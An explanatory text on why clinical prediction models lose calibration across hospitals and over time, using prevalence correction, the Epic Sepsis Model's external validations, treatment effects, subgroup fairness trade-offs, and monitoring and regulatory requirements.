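Some randomised trials have tested whole AI tools. *Artificial intelligence may assist in early detection of decreased ejection fraction* (Balakumar and Chan, 2025) summarises one in which software read hospital patients' electrocardiograms to find hearts that pump too weakly. Doctors who were not heart specialists diagnosed the condition earlier with the software, without ordering more heart ultrasounds. The trial compared care with and without the tool, so we can't tell from it what calibration contributed.

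A trial of calibration would have to count unnecessary procedures as well as diagnoses. At a 5% cut-off, the clinic's miscalibrated, rebalanced model finds all 200 ill patients and the calibrated model finds 155, but the rebalanced model also leads to 8,955 extra scans of healthy people. Recording only the number of cases found would make the rebalanced model look better.

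## Why calibration fails when a model moves to another hospital or ages

Developers usually check calibration on patients from the same hospitals and years as the training data. Doctors then use the model on other patients, often years later. A model that passed the check can give wrong probabilities for these patients even though nobody has changed it.

### When only the prevalence changes

Suppose a referral centre adopts the clinic's model. One in ten of its patients has the disease, compared with one in fifty at the clinic. If ill patients have the same features in both places, and so do healthy ones, each patient's likelihood ratio stays the same and only the starting odds change, from 0.0204 to 0.111, a factor of 5.44. If the model gives a patient a 10% risk, or odds of 1 to 9, the patient's odds at the centre are 0.605, which is a risk of 37.7%. The table shows 10,000 patients at the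 centre.

| Model's prediction | Ill | Healthy | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 225 | 8,224 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 400 | 661 | 37.7% |
| 37.5% | 375 | 115 | 76.5% |
| All patients | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

The AUC is still 0.86, but the model predicts 332 cases instead of 1,000. The centre can correct this by multiplying every patient's predicted odds by 5.44, the same calculation used to reverse the effect of class rebalancing.

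But the prevalence alone is not enough to tell whether this correction is right. Suppose the centre instead sees only the 1,000 clinic patients with a predicted risk of 10% or more. Its prevalence is then 15.5%, yet the model is still calibrated, because the clinic selected these patients based only on the features that the model uses. Correcting for the higher prevalence would raise a correct prediction of 10% to 50%. Family doctors refer patients partly because of symptoms that a model includes and partly because of information that it lacks, so most referral centres probably fall between these two cases.

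*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes a Dutch model designed to help family doctors recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the researchers tested it on 440 patients at a teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis, it ranked them well by risk, with an AUC of 0.80 for a simplified version and 0.84 for the full one. But sepsis was 1.4 to 1.5 times as common as the two versions predicted.

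### Estimating an unknown prevalence

A hospital that has just installed a model may not know its own prevalence, because that requires confirmed diagnoses. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it from the model's predictions alone. The method has four steps:

1. Take the prevalence in the training data as the first guess for the new prevalence.
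2. Correct every new patient's prediction for that guess, with the formula that reverses rebalancing.
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new patients. This average is the next guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

At the referral centre the first guess is 2%, so the first round does not change the predictions, and their average is 3.3%. Correcting the predictions for a prevalence of 3.3% raises their average to 4.8%. The following rounds give 6.3%, 7.5% and 8.3%, and after ten rounds the estimate is 9.8%, close to the true 10%. The estimate rises because more patients have high predictions than would be expected if the current estimate were right. The procedure is an example of the EM algorithm, a general method for fitting models when some of the data, here the diagnoses, are missing.

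Saerens and colleagues tested the method on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 patients from each class, then applied them to patients, 20% of whom belonged to the rarer class.

| Dataset | Estimated prevalence (true value 20%) | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction | Accuracy with the true prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
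| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The corrected labels were nearly as accurate as they would have been with the true prevalence, but accuracy can stay high even when the probabilities are wrong. On artificial data with a true prevalence of 10%, the average estimated prevalence was 14.7%. That error barely affected the labels, but it would make every patient's odds about 1.6 times too high.

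Correcting the predicted probabilities when the prevalence has not changed can slightly lower accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues recommend a statistical test first. The test compares how well the old and the estimated prevalence fit the new patients' features. On the artificial data, it detected every change in prevalence and never indicated one that had not occurred.

The method depends on the same condition as the simple correction. Suppose the clinic's prevalence stays at 2%, but a new blood analyser reads slightly high and moves 400 healthy patients from the 0.5% group to the 10% group. The procedure would count the extra high predictions as extra illness and settle on a prevalence of about 5%. It would then raise the prediction for the top 200 patients from 37.5%, which is still correct, to about 60%. The 10% group's actual risk would have fallen to 6.7%, but its prediction would rise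 to 22%. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* notes that such corrections may fail when the features within a class also change, and proposes dividing each class into subclasses, such as mild and severe cases, whose proportions can change separately. Subclasses would not help with the blood analyser, because it changes the measurements and not the mix of patients.

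### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case of a clinical model failing in new hospitals. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. It is a logistic regression that gives every inpatient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021. It covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model had an AUC of 0.63 and was poorly calibrated. The hospital sent an alert when the score was 6 or higher, which happened in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of those stays (12%) involved sepsis, and the model missed the other 1,709 cases. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given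 timely antibiotics.

Part of the gap comes from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Later studies found similar results elsewhere. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. In one network of nine hospitals, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (12%) and highest at the two with the least (4% and 4.8%). If the hospitals had differed only in how common sepsis was, the AUC would have been the same at all of them, so their patients or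 measurements must have differed too.

### The second version

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses gradient boosting and that a hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this version. It covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to local data. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. The table shows what the scores meant at each site. The likelihood ratio in the fourth column is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate.

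| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that catches 60% of cases | Likelihood ratio of that score or higher | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 5 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 15 | 20% |

If the hospitals differed only in prevalence, the likelihood ratio would be the same in every row. Instead, the likelihood ratio of an alert is about four times as high at MetroHealth as at Michigan. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when they develop it in hospital. At MetroHealth, 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor could not correct this difference.

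The scores are not probabilities. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 visits to their Boston-area hospitals and tested it on 198,494 later visits. However high they set the threshold, no more than half of the patients above it had sepsis. A doctor who read a high score as a percentage would probably overestimate the risk.

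Dutta and colleagues also measured how much the definition matters when the patients and the model stay the same.

| Definition of sepsis | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and the model's training | 2.9% | 0.89 | 5 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 7 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 6 |

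Probabilities that were perfectly calibrated for Sepsis-3 would predict 2.5 times as many SEP-1 cases as actually occur. The model ranks patients best on SEP-1 but has its largest calibration error there. Under every definition, the average error is larger than the share of patients who have sepsis.

A sepsis probability also needs a time limit. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version without local tuning in 31,951 hospital stays. When they judged each stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were right. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know the risk over the next few hours, and a risk calibrated for the whole stay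 would badly mislead them about it.

### Medical care changes

Calibration can also fail at the hospital that developed the model, because treatment improves. EuroSCORE, a European model for the risk of dying after heart surgery, was built on patients from 1995. Nashef, Roques and colleagues report in *EuroSCORE II* (2012) that one version of it predicted that 7.6% of more recent patients would die, but only 3.9% did. These patients were older and sicker, but surgery had become safer. The old model still ranked patients well, but the new one, EuroSCORE II, was better calibrated.

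Ranking measures can miss this kind of drift entirely, because they depend only on the order of the scores. Dutta and colleagues calculated two ranking measures every week, the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and found no drift in about five months.

### Predictions change the outcomes that test them

Doctors who act on a prediction can prevent the predicted event. Suppose the clinic's three risks are for a complication within a month, and a drug prevents 60% of complications. Doctors give the drug to the 1,000 patients whose risk is 5% or more. The model predicts 155 complications among them, but only 62 occur. An analyst who did not know about the drug would conclude that the model overestimates risk and would lower its predictions from 10% to 4% and from 37.5% to 15%.

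Still using a 5% cut-off, the doctors would then stop treating the 800 patients in the middle group, and complications in that group would rise from 32 to 80. The recalibrated model would correctly predict the risk for patients who receive the drug, but the doctors needed to know the risk without it. To estimate that risk, the analyst has to record who was treated and account for it, which is difficult when doctors treat nearly everyone above the cut-off.

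Sepsis alerts can have the opposite effect and make their own predictions look correct. The Sepsis-3 definition counts a patient as infected only if a doctor has ordered a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, making the patient more likely to meet the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured. They consider a large effect unlikely, since sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

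A model can also base its predictions on the actions of the doctors it is supposed to warn. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as a feature. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. With only the scores from before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis, such as a blood culture or antibiotics, it was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. At a hospital whose doctors order antibiotics earlier or later, the same order would mean a different risk, and the model's calibration would change.

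The second version does better on this test. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 at the four health systems when measured against the first sign of doctors' suspicion. In the Boston hospitals, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

### Calibrated overall, wrong for a subgroup

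A model can predict the right number of cases in a hospital and still be wrong about groups within it. The version of the clinic's model that ignores smoking predicts a 10% risk both for smokers whose risk is 15% and for non-smokers whose risk is 5%. If the model moves to a hospital with more smokers, it will also underestimate the total number of cases.

A developer could add smoking to the model and make it calibrated in both groups. That does not make its errors equally common in both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that it generally can't. Write π for a group's prevalence, a for the average predicted risk of its ill members and b for that of its healthy members. If the model only ever predicted 0% or 100%, a would be the sensitivity and b the false-positive rate. In a calibrated group the average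 prediction equals the prevalence:

π × a + (1 − π) × b = π

Rearranging gives

π / (1 − π) = b / (1 − a)

If a and b were the same in two groups, the right-hand side would be too, so the groups would have the same prevalence. The only exception is a perfect model, with a = 1 and b = 0. If an imperfect model is calibrated in two groups with different prevalences, its average prediction for ill patients, for healthy patients, or for both must therefore differ between the groups.

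For example, suppose 4,000 of the clinic's patients are 65 or older, with a prevalence of 3.5%, and 6,000 are younger, with a prevalence of 1%. The model's three predicted risks are exactly right in both age groups, and the doctors use a 5% cut-off.

| | 65 or older | Under 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 0.5%, 10% and 37.5% | 3,200, 640 and 160 | 5,800, 160 and 40 |
| Ill patients | 140 | 60 |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 15.5% | 15.5% |
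| Sensitivity | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 17.5% | 2.8% |

The model misses almost half of the younger patients who are ill and flags six times as large a share of healthy older people as of healthy younger people, so it looks unfair to both groups. To give both groups the same sensitivity, the clinic would have to flag about 4,400 more younger patients whose risk is only 0.5%, while older patients with the same risk would go without the scan. For a treatment decision that depends on the patient's own risk, calibration within groups seems the better aim, because a 10% prediction then means the same at any age.

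The hospital stays that Tuttle and colleagues studied show the same pattern. At a score of 25 or higher, the Epic model detected 35% of sepsis cases among patients under 34 and 67% among those over 69. It flagged 0.8% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group, so these rates would be expected to differ even with a calibrated model. But 23% of the flagged younger patients had sepsis, compared with 14% of the flagged older patients. The same scores may therefore mean a higher risk in younger patients, although the estimate for them is based on only about 19 detected cases. Differences between racial groups were smaller, with sepsis in 14% of flagged white patients and 16% of flagged Black patients.

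### A hospital with too few events

Large centres supply most training data, so small hospitals may need recalibration most, but they have the fewest events to recalibrate with. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, two small rural hospitals together had 102 sepsis cases in 11,215 visits (0.9%) over more than five months, or 31 cases by the surveillance definition.

A hospital that used the clinic's model on 2,000 patients a year, with a prevalence of 1%, would expect 20 cases a year, but chance alone would make the number vary between about 12 and 29. It would need five years of data to reach the 100 events needed to refit the intercept reliably, and care would change during that time.

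If the hospital refits the intercept after one year anyway, the 95% interval for the correction runs from multiplying the odds by 0.6 to multiplying them by 1.6. A patient whose true risk is 10% could then get a prediction anywhere from about 6% to 15%. The method of Saerens and colleagues estimates prevalence without diagnoses, but it is less precise here. With 2,000 patients and a model like the clinic's, its estimate of a 1% prevalence would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, about three times that of counting the 20 cases.

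The hospital can do better by borrowing from others. Suppose a network of similar hospitals finds that their calibration intercepts typically vary by about 0.3 around an average of 0. The small hospital's own intercept is −0.6, with a standard error of 0.25. Weighting the two sources by their precision gives

−0.6 × 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.25²) = −0.35

This correction lowers a prediction of 10% to 7.2%, whereas the hospital's own data alone would lower it to 5.7%. As more cases accumulate, the standard error shrinks and the local data get more weight.

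Detecting drift is just as hard. A hospital that expects 20 cases a year and raises an alarm at 30 or more would have a false alarm about once in 45 years. But if the risk rose by half, it would notice in any one year only about half the time. A hospital that expects 200 cases would notice the same rise almost at once.

### Local checks and monitoring

Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients before relying on it. The safest way is to run the model silently, with nobody seeing its scores, as Dutta and colleagues and Tuttle and colleagues both did. This shows how the model performs on local patients without its scores affecting their outcomes. Once the alerts start, later checks have to allow for the effects of treatment.

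Many hospitals are slow to replace a model even after independent tests have found it inadequate. As of August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the second sepsis model, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. There is little evidence on other models. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis patients in intensive care, finds that fewer than half of the studies tested their model on outside data. Many of the models were built from the same few public databases, so studies that agree may not be independent evidence.

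Monitoring after installation is rarer still. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for it, and describes current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* reviews the published advice and concludes that hospitals need more guidance on how to monitor these tools.

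There is no agreed schedule for updates. Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes retesting devices at intervals that grow longer as a device proves stable. This would find unstable models early and save effort on the rest, but a model that has been stable for years can still fail the month after a laboratory changes its equipment. Hospitals would therefore also need to retest after any change in measurements, treatment or the definition of the disease. The simplest useful check compares the number of predicted cases with the number observed, both overall and among patients near the cut-off, where an error changes decisions.

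Some newer methods try to detect problems without waiting for diagnoses. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a system, mainly for medical images, that flags low-confidence AI results in real time. They urge policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring. Radiologists can use these flags to decide which scans to read again, but checking whether a model is still calibrated requires data on patient outcomes.

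### What guidelines and regulators ask

The most specific requirements are in *TRIPOD+AI* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers should state how they measured performance (calibration is given as an example), report results in important subgroups and describe any updating of the model. If they rebalanced their data to address class imbalance, they should explain why and how, and say whether they recalibrated the model afterwards.

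The checklist covers what researchers report, not how good a model must be, and they can follow it and still report briefly. Wong and colleagues used it for their study of the second Epic model. They put calibration curves for all four health systems in the supplement, and the article itself gives no calibration figures.

The US FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers test a device in relevant subgroups of patients and plan how to monitor it after release. Separate FDA guidance on predetermined change control plans lets a manufacturer describe future changes, such as retraining, in its original application and then make them without applying again. This could make recalibration easier for regulated devices. Neither document sets a required level of calibration, and decision support software that is not regulated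 as a device does not go through this review.

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), most AI medical devices that need outside assessment are high-risk. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. When they do, providers will have to ensure an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the product's life, state the accuracy measures in the instructions, monitor the system after sale and use data that suit the place where customers will use it. The Act leaves the choice of accuracy measures largely to providers and standards bodies, so a company might meet the accuracy requirement with sensitivity and specificity alone.

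Published studies often omit calibration too. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for clinical prediction, and 79% of them did not address calibration. The 2026 review of Epic's tools, which covers 22 studies and more than 2.3 million patients, excluded any study that did not report an AUC. It also collected sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but no measure of calibration.
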